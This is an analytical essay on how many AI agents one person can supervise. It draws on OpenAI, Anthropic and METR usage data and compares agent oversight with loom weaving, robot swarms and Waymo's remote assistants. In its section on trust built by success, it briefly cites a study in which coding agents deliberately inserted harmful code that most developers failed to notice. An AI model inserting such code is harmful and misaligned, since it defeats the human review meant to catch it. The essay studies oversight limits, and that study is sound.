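OpenAI's figures for concurrency include subagents, which inflates them. In September the company reported that a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once, and by October more than two-thirds averaged a daily peak of at least four. Both counts use the busiest moment of the day. Suppose a researcher asks one agent to investigate a bug, and that agent starts three subagents to search the logs for two minutes. She reaches a peak of four, although she wrote only one brief and will read only one answer.

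### How often somebody has to step in

OpenAI also had a model classify researchers' sessions by whether the agent succeeded and whether a person had to intervene. Its September report found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed an intervention, based on sessions from January to July and excluding those with uncertain outcomes. The November report used an updated method and counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it unaided. By that measure, the success rate for tasks of the same length rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

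Some of the remaining 65% presumably succeeded after a correction. If half of all successes in October involved an intervention, the total success rate would have been around 70%. Suppose a task would take a person six hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes her half an hour. If she has to redo every attempt that the agent didn't finish unaided, she spends an average of 4.4 hours per task. If 35% of attempts succeed unaided, another 35% succeed after half an hour of steering, and she has to redo the other 30%, the average is about 2.5 hours. The half hour of steering is a guess, because OpenAI counted interventions without timing them, and one could be anything from a one-line answer to an afternoon of debugging.

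The amount of help also depends on the kind of work. At the success rates OpenAI reported for August to mid-October, about two in ten agents monitoring training runs would need a person's help, compared with seven or eight in ten agents writing code to run finished models. A researcher could plausibly supervise ten monitoring agents alongside other work, but supervising ten coding agents would take up most of the day.

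Researchers' accounts suggest that agents need the most help with judgment. The people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' poor judgment of which research was worth doing. They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but that Codex helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer is better evidence of enthusiasm than of a measured gain.

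Agents have also reduced how often researchers need each other's help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical help channel also declined. Counts of agents per person leave out the time this saved the people who used to answer questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best published data on interventions by users outside a leading laboratory. It covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened slightly. Anthropic suggests that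 new users may explain the decline, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

Turns this short leave little time to manage a second agent. By the fan-out formula, a person keeping three agents busy has about 22 seconds to deal with each one if turns last 45 seconds, and more than 22 minutes if they last 45 minutes. Since most turns are short, it isn't surprising that most people run one agent at a time, though the data come from different products and months.

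By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, so the user has to stay with the session. New users turned these approvals off completely in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction under any system.

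Users can interrupt an agent only when they are watching it, so the interruption rate can't measure how many mistakes they missed because they were busy in another window.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for half a million stops and half a million interruptions. When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for a password or other access (12%). A better brief could have prevented many of these last two kinds of stop. Choices between approaches are harder to settle beforehand, because the person may not know there is a choice until the agent has looked at the code. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

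On complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This helps someone running several sessions, who may not be watching when an agent goes wrong. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At the December rate, a person who completes three sessions in parallel still steps in about ten times, in addition to writing the briefs and reading the results.

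Agents have since become able to do much more alone. The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, but the increase is so large that last winter's turn lengths and intervention counts are probably out of date.

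### Seven people at METR

The company data don't show whether people who run more agents get more done. METR studied this directly, using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven members of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One model condensed the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. METR told GPT-5 not to count failed or abandoned work, agent setup, or fixes for trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

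METR then divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, which it measured by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The resulting savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 when METR allowed for variation between days. The table gives each person's central estimate and the average number of agents active while they had at least one session going. The fourth column shows each person's savings factor divided by their number of main agents, the ones they dealt with directly.

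| Staff member | Main agents | Main agents and subagents | Savings factor | Savings factor per main agent | Hours a day using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

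The person with the most agents saved the most time, and the person with the fewest saved the least. Savings per agent also rise, from 2.0 for G to 5.0 for A, so the number of agents can't explain the whole difference. A must also have gotten more from each agent, or given them work that shows larger savings.

METR's description of how A works supports both possibilities. He writes detailed plans that include instructions for verifying the result, and his agents can then sometimes run for one to three hours or more while he starts others. His largest single saving came from two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, which GPT-5 estimated would take a human about 13 hours. Someone with many long, well-defined jobs like this will save more time on each and can more easily run several at once, so the extra agents may not be the cause of the savings. A also used Claude Code for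 more than eleven hours a day on 26 days of the month, so he had far more practice than anyone else in the group.

METR regards the savings factors as soft upper bounds on how much more productive these people became. One reason is that AI leads people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests, about half were work that the staff member responsible would not have done without AI, and these accounted for 47% of the estimated human time. If such work were worthless, a savings factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2. It is presumably worth something, but less than the work people would have done anyway.

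GPT-5's estimates also tend to be high. METR compared them with 34 human estimates, and in most cases the model's was longer. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two or three of the human ones. The model sometimes counted a task as successful because the user had left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid an earlier one's work. Its estimates also assumed a generic experienced engineer, whereas the staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have been faster. When METR asked several of them how much faster they had worked on particular days, every answer was below the calculated figure.

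The factors also apply only to work done with Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings at a factor of 1 has an overall factor of 2.5.

METR's method of counting human time can also miss time spent reviewing, the part of the work that matters most for supervision. A person who studies a finished change for half an hour without typing anything to the agent adds nothing to the measured time, while a single short message counts as ten minutes. The measured total could be too low or too high, but someone who checks work carefully will look more efficient by this method than they are.

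Still, the study captures parallel work, which earlier experiments could not. In METR's first randomized trial, developers had to complete one issue at a time, so they could not gain from working on several at once.

### Two to five working agents, and dozens of open ones

People who run agents in parallel mostly seem to run two to five at once. Most Codex users outside OpenAI who run parallel agents peak at two, A at METR averaged 2.3, and peaks of four or five are common at OpenAI. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed for ParallelPilot all used parallel sessions regularly, but spent less than half of their coding time that way.

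That range agrees with the theory but is only weak evidence for it, because the running example's 3.5 sessions depend on assumed times, and other plausible times would give two or ten. A proper test would measure running time, handling time and concurrency for the same people and check whether the measurements fit the formula.

METR's data do match the more specific prediction that, however many sessions a person opens, the average number of agents at work can't exceed what her handling time allows. That limit is 2.5 in the running example. On average, only 2.3 of A's main agents were active, though he often has more than ten terminals open. The example's times are invented, so the closeness of 2.3 to 2.5 is a coincidence, but the theory predicts a large gap between open sessions and active agents for somebody who has reached his limit. If an agent was always waiting for A, each hour of agent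 work took about 26 minutes of his time.

The theory explains less well why most people outside OpenAI never run two agents at once. Even by a pessimistic estimate, they have enough attention to supervise a second agent on a long task. They may have too few separate tasks, face usage limits, or not want to work that way. Their low numbers are therefore weak evidence that attention limits how many agents people run.

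OpenAI's researchers are a better test because they face few of these obstacles. Their agents' running time per person rose by more than 80% between mid-August and October, but it should have leveled off if the researchers had reached a fixed limit. This suggests that the limit can move, although some of the increase may come from subagents, overnight runs or work that nobody examined closely.

Reports of dozens of agents are consistent with this, given which agents they include. Some include sessions that need nothing at the moment, like many of Duthu's dozen. Others include agents that check or plan for other agents, like some of the 50 that Kam's engineers may have running, or agents that share a single project, like the 64 that rewrote Bun. A count can also include agents doing nothing useful. A sometimes runs an agent in a loop that repeats the same instructions until the job is complete,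 and METR notes that this may inflate the figures when the agent keeps running without real work to do.

Sustained use on that scale was rare in mid-2026, even where agents were most popular. The 71 hours a day at OpenAI's 99th percentile equal about three agents running around the clock, or seven during a ten-hour day. That figure grew by nearly 88% in the two months to June. Johnston and colleagues excluded agents that a script had started in bulk. Including them would have raised some people's totals, but a person doesn't supervise those agents one by one.

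One person can run more agents when an orchestrator works through a backlog of tasks and the person steps in only if something fails. Osmani calls this "management by exception" in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. The number of agents she can supervise then depends mainly on how often they fail. Suppose 50 agents each finish a task every hour, and each exception takes her six minutes. She spends half of every hour on exceptions if one task in ten needs her, and the whole hour if one in five does.

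## Evidence from other work where one person supervises many

Long before AI agents existed, people managed machines by stepping in only when needed. In the 1840s, one weaver looked after several power looms. More recently, one person has commanded a swarm of a hundred robots, and about 70 people answer requests for help from a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis. These cases show what allowed one person to take on more machines and what the drawbacks were.

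### Looms at Lowell

A power loom weaves by itself until a thread breaks or the yarn in its shuttle runs out. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, used weaving manuals, manufacturers' accounts and working museum looms to estimate how often that happened. At a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1835, the shuttle carried yarn across the cloth about 130 times a minute and ran out every seven minutes or so. Replacing it took about 12 seconds, plus the time to back the loom up if it had kept running with an empty shuttle. A lengthwise thread broke about every 46 minutes and took a minute to fix. When a weaver tended several looms, one sometimes stopped while the weaver was busy at another, which is another example of the machine interference problem.

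Between 1835 and 1855, the average number of looms per weaver in one of the mill's rooms rose from 1.84 to 3.43. Output per loom hardly changed, going from 3.9 to 3.8 yards an hour, so each weaver made about 80% more cloth an hour. The mill used the same looms throughout. An earlier search of the records by William Lazonick and Thomas Brush found only two technical changes that might have affected output. Bessen estimates that together they raised it by at most 7%, or about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.9% annual growth in output per weaver. Rising wages, which encourage a mill to use more machines per worker, explain another 0.1 points. Bessen attributes most of the rest to skill, as weavers learned to anticipate stoppages, catch faults before they spread, and coordinate their work across looms.

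The clearest evidence comes from 1842, when the mills gave each weaver a third loom during a depression. The weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. Speed and output per loom took about a year and a half to recover. If output per loom at first fell by the same 15%, a weaver with three looms was already making about 27% more cloth than with two. The rest of the eventual 50% gain came only after she had learned to manage all three.

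Some historians think the weavers simply worked harder. Bessen replies that they had the strongest reason to do so in June and July 1842, when they had the extra loom and the mill still paid the old rate per yard. Output per weaver didn't clearly rise until early 1844, by which time the rate was 28% lower. He accepts that they may also have put in more effort, and his estimate of the contribution of skill could include some of that effort, because it is mostly what remains after he rules out other causes. The economic historian Gregory Clark favors effort as the explanation for a similar pattern around 1900, when the number of looms per weaver varied widely between countries even though the looms were much the same.

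A new weaver learning to run two looms made 2,783 fewer yards of cloth than an experienced weaver would have made. With three looms, the shortfall was 10,502 yards. These shortfalls equal about 29 and 73 days of work at full output.

Over the whole century, inventions contributed more than skill. Output per weaver grew by about 3.2% a year, of which Bessen attributes 2.1 percentage points to inventions and other changes and 1.0 to learning on the job. Over a hundred years, the first compounds to about an eightfold increase and the second to a 2.7-fold increase. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012), reports that the main effect of skill was to reduce the time workers spent monitoring the looms, a measure that applies directly to agents.

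Running a loom faster produced more cloth per loom but saved the weaver no time per yard, because the yarn still ran out after the same length of cloth. She had to attend to the loom sooner, and Danjou makes the same complaint about faster agents. The weft fork did save her time, by stopping the loom when the crosswise yarn broke or ran out. Earlier looms kept running, and she might have to undo hundreds of passes of the shuttle. American mills mostly adopted the weft fork in the 1870s. Another Lowell mill had two looms per weaver in 1838 and 5.7 in 1876, after it had installed weft forks and a better power supply, though some of that increase must also have come from skill.

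### A swarm of a hundred robots

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a field exercise in which one person at a time commanded a swarm of a hundred robots. The laboratory studies of fan-out had suggested that one person couldn't manage so many. Olsen and Wood's volunteers kept at most about five simulated robots moving, and some of Cummings and Mitchell's operators had trouble with four drones.

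The exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. It was the last in OFFSET, a program run by the military research agency DARPA. The swarm had to search the town for tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and useful intelligence, and act on what it found. On the main days, the swarm had 80 to 95 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that the commander directed in the same way.

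The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked mostly with groups of vehicles. The team had prepared a mission plan, and the commander decided when to start each phase and issued further orders as information came in, such as to survey a particular building. Software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones with low batteries flew back on their own and were replaced. On November 16, the plan for launching 91 real vehicles contained eight orders, so the commander began with eight jobs to follow, which is much closer than 91 to the number of sessions that developers report.

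Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload by recording heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these into a score out of 100 every five seconds and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

Workload depended on more than the number of vehicles. For the first 35 minutes on November 16, the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched. The commander deployed 74 different vehicles in that time, and 16.2% of the scores showed overload. Over the rest of the shift, the commander deployed 103 vehicles, but only 4.7% of the scores showed overload. The pace seems to have been harder to handle than the size of the swarm. The visitors may also have had an effect, because the commander reported the highest possible level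 of stress shortly before the start, and stress raises heart rate.

The commander's workload score was highest when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning vehicles had finished their jobs or been knocked out of the exercise. The longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Both cases support Olsen and Goodrich's view that understanding the situation is probably the main limit on fan-out. The next day's average workload was almost as high, even though network failures kept the whole swarm on the ground early in the shift, when the commander still had to get the system working.

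The exercise was a demonstration with only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The algorithm had never been trained on this kind of work. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different job. The scores also don't show whether two commanders would have finished more of the mission than one, though the two did work together on the final shift, with 140 real vehicles. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams calls the work a first step toward collecting more data, not a final solution.

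### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the highest ratio in regular commercial use. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time. That is 43 vehicles per assistant, but some of those vehicles may be parked or charging. The fleet drives just over four million miles a week. If a car on the road averages 15 miles an hour including stops, about 1,600 are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant.

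When a Waymo car's software meets something it can't interpret, it sends a question to a human assistant and can accept or reject the advice. The assistants don't watch particular cars, so any free assistant can presumably take the next question, as in the factory where ten mechanics share all sixty machines. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Only this team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

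All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their self-driving cars need remote help. Waymo did claim that its requests per mile had "materially reduced," according to Tech Daily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. The company also told the senator that the car's own system resolves most requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

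Waymo's totals set an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides, so assistants can help for at most about a minute and three-quarters per ride on average. The true figure is lower because assistants also wait for requests, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. If each request takes a minute, the cars need help about once every 11 miles, or roughly once a ride, when assistants are busy half of the time, but only once every 113 miles when they are busy 5% of the time. The ratio of cars to assistants is the same in both cases, so by itself it is poor evidence of how independent the cars are.

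In its reply, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that a truck whose request goes unanswered should still be safe, for example because it can pull off the freeway. Motional's reply, which the senator's office published together with Aurora's, describes a car that stops and sends a proposed plan with its question, so the remote assistant often only has to approve it. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved the car's ability to change lanes and steer around things, that share fell to about 6%. Engineers can therefore reduce a common kind of request to a small share of the total, though these percentages don't show whether the total itself fell.

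An assistant who sees a situation only briefly can also make it worse. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car was able to reject bad advice but followed it in this case. A person supervising several agents is in a similar position when she gets a question from a session she hasn't looked at for an hour. She may answer quickly and get it wrong, and an agent is even less able than a car to check her answer against the facts.

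### How far the comparison with agents goes

All three ratios leave out support workers who make them possible. At Lowell, other workers prepared the lengthwise threads and repaired the looms. At Fort Campbell, a crew changed batteries and watched for safety, and somebody walked through the launch area to "revive" drones knocked out during the exercise. Waymo also has a response team. A full count for agents would include the colleagues who review the extra work, such as those who had to read Duthu's additional code changes.

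The largest difference is that a person has to read an agent's work even when the agent succeeds. Nobody has to study a taxi ride that ended safely, so Waymo's assistants deal almost entirely with exceptions. If one person had 43 agents, each working for five hours on a task, an agent would finish about every seven minutes, but in the running example the person needs twelve minutes to write each brief and eighteen to read each result. Waymo's ratio is therefore a reasonable model only for agents that need no individual brief and whose successful work needs no reading, such as those that monitor training runs.

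Failures are also harder to notice in an agent's work than in a loom's. If a loom kept weaving with a broken thread, a weaver could see the fault in the cloth, but invented figures in a spreadsheet look just like real ones. The weft fork saved human time by stopping the loom before it added more bad work to undo. A test that halts an agent at its first wrong step does the same, but no such device exists for a report whose argument is weak.

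Practice probably helps people supervise agents too, but they get less of it than the weavers did. At the 1835 rate, a weaver with two looms replaced an empty shuttle about 175 times in a twelve-and-a-half-hour day, and her looms stayed the same for decades. A person who supervises agents may handle four dissimilar tasks a day, and a new model can replace the old one before she has learned how the old one tends to behave. Her skill at dividing up work and writing briefs should stay useful longer than her sense of which mistakes to expect from a particular model.

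The number of looms each weaver ran depended on more than how much a person could attend to. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, finds that a third loom would have been unprofitable before 1842. By then cloth was cheaper, so the output lost in training cost less. The mills were also beginning to hire local residents, who stayed longer than the farm girls they had employed. English weavers, who earned less and whose unions resisted adding looms, ran fewer than Americans did. Likewise, the number of agents people run today partly reflects prices, habits and employers' decisions.

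Experimenting with agents is also much less risky. The mills lost about 15% of a year's output per loom when they added the third loom, whereas a person who tries a fourth agent for a week risks mainly some of her own time. But the mills could judge the result by measuring cloth, while she would have to check whether the quality of her work had fallen as well as whether she had produced more.

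## Whether supervision gets worse as sessions multiply

A person who opens more sessions may check each one less carefully, which can make her output look better. In the running example, half of the agents' attempts fail and each failure takes three hours to repair. Suppose she misses one failure in ten with two sessions open and three in ten with six. Because she makes fewer repairs, her handling time falls from 111 minutes per task to 93, and she can finish up to 19% more tasks. But the share of finished tasks with an unnoticed failure rises from 5% to 15%. She loses time overall if a missed failure takes more than three hours to repair later, which is likely because other work may depend on it by then.

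A direct test would have people review the same work, with planted mistakes, while running different numbers of sessions. None of the studies discussed so far did this. But there is separate evidence for three ways supervision could get worse: people lose track of a task when they leave it, agents write more than anyone can read, and people check less once an agent has a record of success.

### Losing track of a task

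Even a very short interruption can make people lose their place. In experiments that the psychologists Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick reported in 2014, people had to carry out a series of steps in the right order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Programmers have more to remember, and in 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 of them, Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber found that those interrupted in the middle of an edit resumed it within a minute only about 10% of the time.

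In that research, the interrupted task stayed as it was until the person came back. An agent keeps working, so its user has to remember what she asked for and find out what has changed since. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran five or six sessions at a time and was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." Others lost track of which session was working on which feature. Running three sessions at once was most common. One person sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud, but nobody else had ever run more than eight.

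Handling time includes the time it takes to rebuild context, and the quality of supervision suffers only if the supervisor skips that step. If a session needs her three times and she takes four minutes each time to work out where things stand, she spends twelve minutes per task rebuilding context. Someone with two other agents waiting will be tempted to answer from memory instead. There is weak evidence of such an effect among the Rome judges, whose decisions drew slightly fewer appeals when they returned to each case sooner.

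The number of switches probably matters more than the number of sessions. Duthu may lose less context with a dozen sessions, most of them waiting for colleagues, than he would with three agents that each ask a question every ten minutes. A person can also switch less without closing any sessions by letting finished work wait and reviewing it in one sitting, though this leaves the agents idle some of the time.

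### More text than anyone can read

Long and colleagues cite a measurement of coding agents producing 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second, compared with about 5.3 for an adult reader. The reading speed comes from Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading research, which put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. Long and colleagues converted this to tokens by counting each token as three-quarters of a word. At these rates, one agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, and three agents writing at once produce roughly 19 to 26 times as much as one person can read in the same time.

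Agents stop writing while they wait for tests and other programs to run, but code usually takes longer to read than ordinary prose. In a 2026 blog post, Blake Crosley estimates that people read 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while agents produce 140 to 200. Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that one task given to Claude leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, which would take a little over 13 minutes to read at Brysbaert's reading speed.

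Much of this text doesn't need to be read. Someone who trusts the tests, for example, can skip a log of 400 that passed. In the running example, she has eighteen minutes to read each result, enough for 360 to 720 lines of code at Crosley's rates. She can read all of a 300-line change, however much else the agent wrote along the way, but at most about a quarter of a 3,000-line change, so the quality of that review depends on which lines she chooses to read.

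Developers often decide what to check by skimming. Long and colleagues cite a study in which developers frequently skimmed or ignored long records of an agent's actions to save effort. Others use AI to decide. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports on a survey of developers, nearly all of whom had some experience with AI in code review. Of those surveyed, 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved attention. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests may have pushed developers toward AI review.

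Using AI to choose what to read can work better than skimming, because a model can go through all 3,000 lines and point to the 50 that handle payments. But a person who reads only those 50 lines will miss a serious error elsewhere unless the model flagged it too. Using AI also adds some reading, since 89% of the developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid.

### Trust built by success

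Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed decades of experiments on how people work with automated systems and described two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on a decision aid instead of checking for oneself, so that people miss problems the aid fails to flag or follow its wrong advice.

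Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. A developer who writes a design document while three agents run is in much the same situation. Doing other work while the agents run provides much of the gain from delegation, but it also creates the conditions for complacency.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than expected if both reviewers rely on the same automatic check.

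It is uncertain how far this applies to agents. Much of the research concerned people monitoring equipment in real time, as pilots do. A pilot who looks away at the wrong moment can miss a warning, whereas finished code can wait until the developer has time for it. Complacency may therefore be a greater danger while agents are running, when the developer could still stop one that has gone wrong, than when she reviews the result. But Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which most of the developers failed to notice harmful code that the agents had deliberately inserted.

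Some loss of vigilance is reasonable as agents improve. When half of the attempts fail, she finds a failure for every 36 minutes of reading. If only one in fifty failed, she would have to read for 15 hours to find one, and reading everything would be worthwhile only if missing that failure would lose her more than 15 hours. The danger is in trusting an agent with one kind of task because it did well on another. Thirty small display fixes without a mistake are little evidence of how an agent will handle a change to the payment code, even though it reports both in the same window and summarizes both just as positively.

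The three problems call for different remedies. Reviewing in one sitting helps with lost context but doesn't reduce the amount to read. Smaller changes are easier to read but don't correct misplaced trust, and may increase it by producing a longer run of successes. A person could check whether she is still paying attention by rereading a few randomly chosen accepted results each week and counting the mistakes she had missed. This takes time, but she would also learn whether a fourth session had made her less careful.

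### Fatigue

Two studies from early 2026 suggest that supervising AI is tiring. Tired people are presumably worse at remembering, reading and doubting, but neither study measured how well people supervised.

*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by Boston Consulting Group and researchers at the University of California, Riverside. People whose use of AI required more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Reading and interpreting a model's text counted as high-oversight work, while letting an agent complete administrative tasks did not. Respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more.

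The term "brain fry" comes from a separate question, in which 14% of the AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. They also reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors than other respondents, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Of this group, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the other respondents.

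The finding on errors is the most relevant but among the least certain. People counted their own mistakes, and someone who feels exhausted may remember more of them. The question also named excessive use of AI as the cause, so anyone who answered yes was accepting that explanation along with the symptom. A heavy workload may be what leads people to use more tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes. The survey also counted tools rather than parallel sessions, so a developer running six Claude Code sessions uses one tool, while a marketer who uses four chatbots one at a time uses four.

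For a study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, Ye spent eight months observing work at a technology company of about 200 people and conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that AI intensified work in three ways. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept more tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings, and some ran several agents at the same time.

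*In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that employees did more even where the company did not require them to use AI, partly because AI made tasks so easy to start. Employees then felt pressure when they saw colleagues doing more. One worker had expected to save time and work less, but ended up working as much as before or more.

Ye had watched people work, so the study doesn't depend entirely on what they remembered. People described momentum and new abilities when they talked about particular moments with AI, but they described being busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. This also bears on the survey, because a questionnaire about particular moments could produce quite different results from one about work as a whole.

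Ye thinks that constant switching and too little rest could impair judgment and increase errors over time. This is plausible, but the study observed one company and had no comparison group or measure of errors. It provides better evidence that parallel work can fill the pauses in a day than that the work gets worse.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on the other side comes from a mid-sized business software company where developers' output doubled without a rise in the share of work that had to be undone. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

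| | Before the goal | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. AI may not account for all of the growth. He and his colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times, but they can't tell how much of the rest came from changes that reached everyone at once, such as better models or automated reviewers.

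Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. If reviewers had started approving many obviously broken changes, at least one of these measures should have risen. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

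Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Human review declined across the company's code in general, so the decline doesn't look like carelessness about AI's work in particular.

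Reviewers had to cover more code with the same amount of attention. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found no problems, or only a glance. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose much faster than their share of the total. If 11% went without human review at first and 32% did after the total had tripled, the company was merging about nine times as many unreviewed changes as before.

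Reverts are a narrow measure of harm because somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo the whole change. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and a confusing design may only slow down whoever modifies it next. Developers often fix small defects with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than new features, 2.6 times compared with 2.1, but the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

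The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but pull requests rose more, so the share fell. Weaker review could itself keep the number of reverts down, since a person who hasn't read a change is less likely to know that it caused a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

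The study also didn't record how many agents each developer ran at once. The doubled load per reviewer is its closest equivalent to one person running twice as many sessions. It suggests that people with twice as much work do as much careful review as before but can't extend it to the additional work. It is unknown whether the extra approvals let in serious mistakes.

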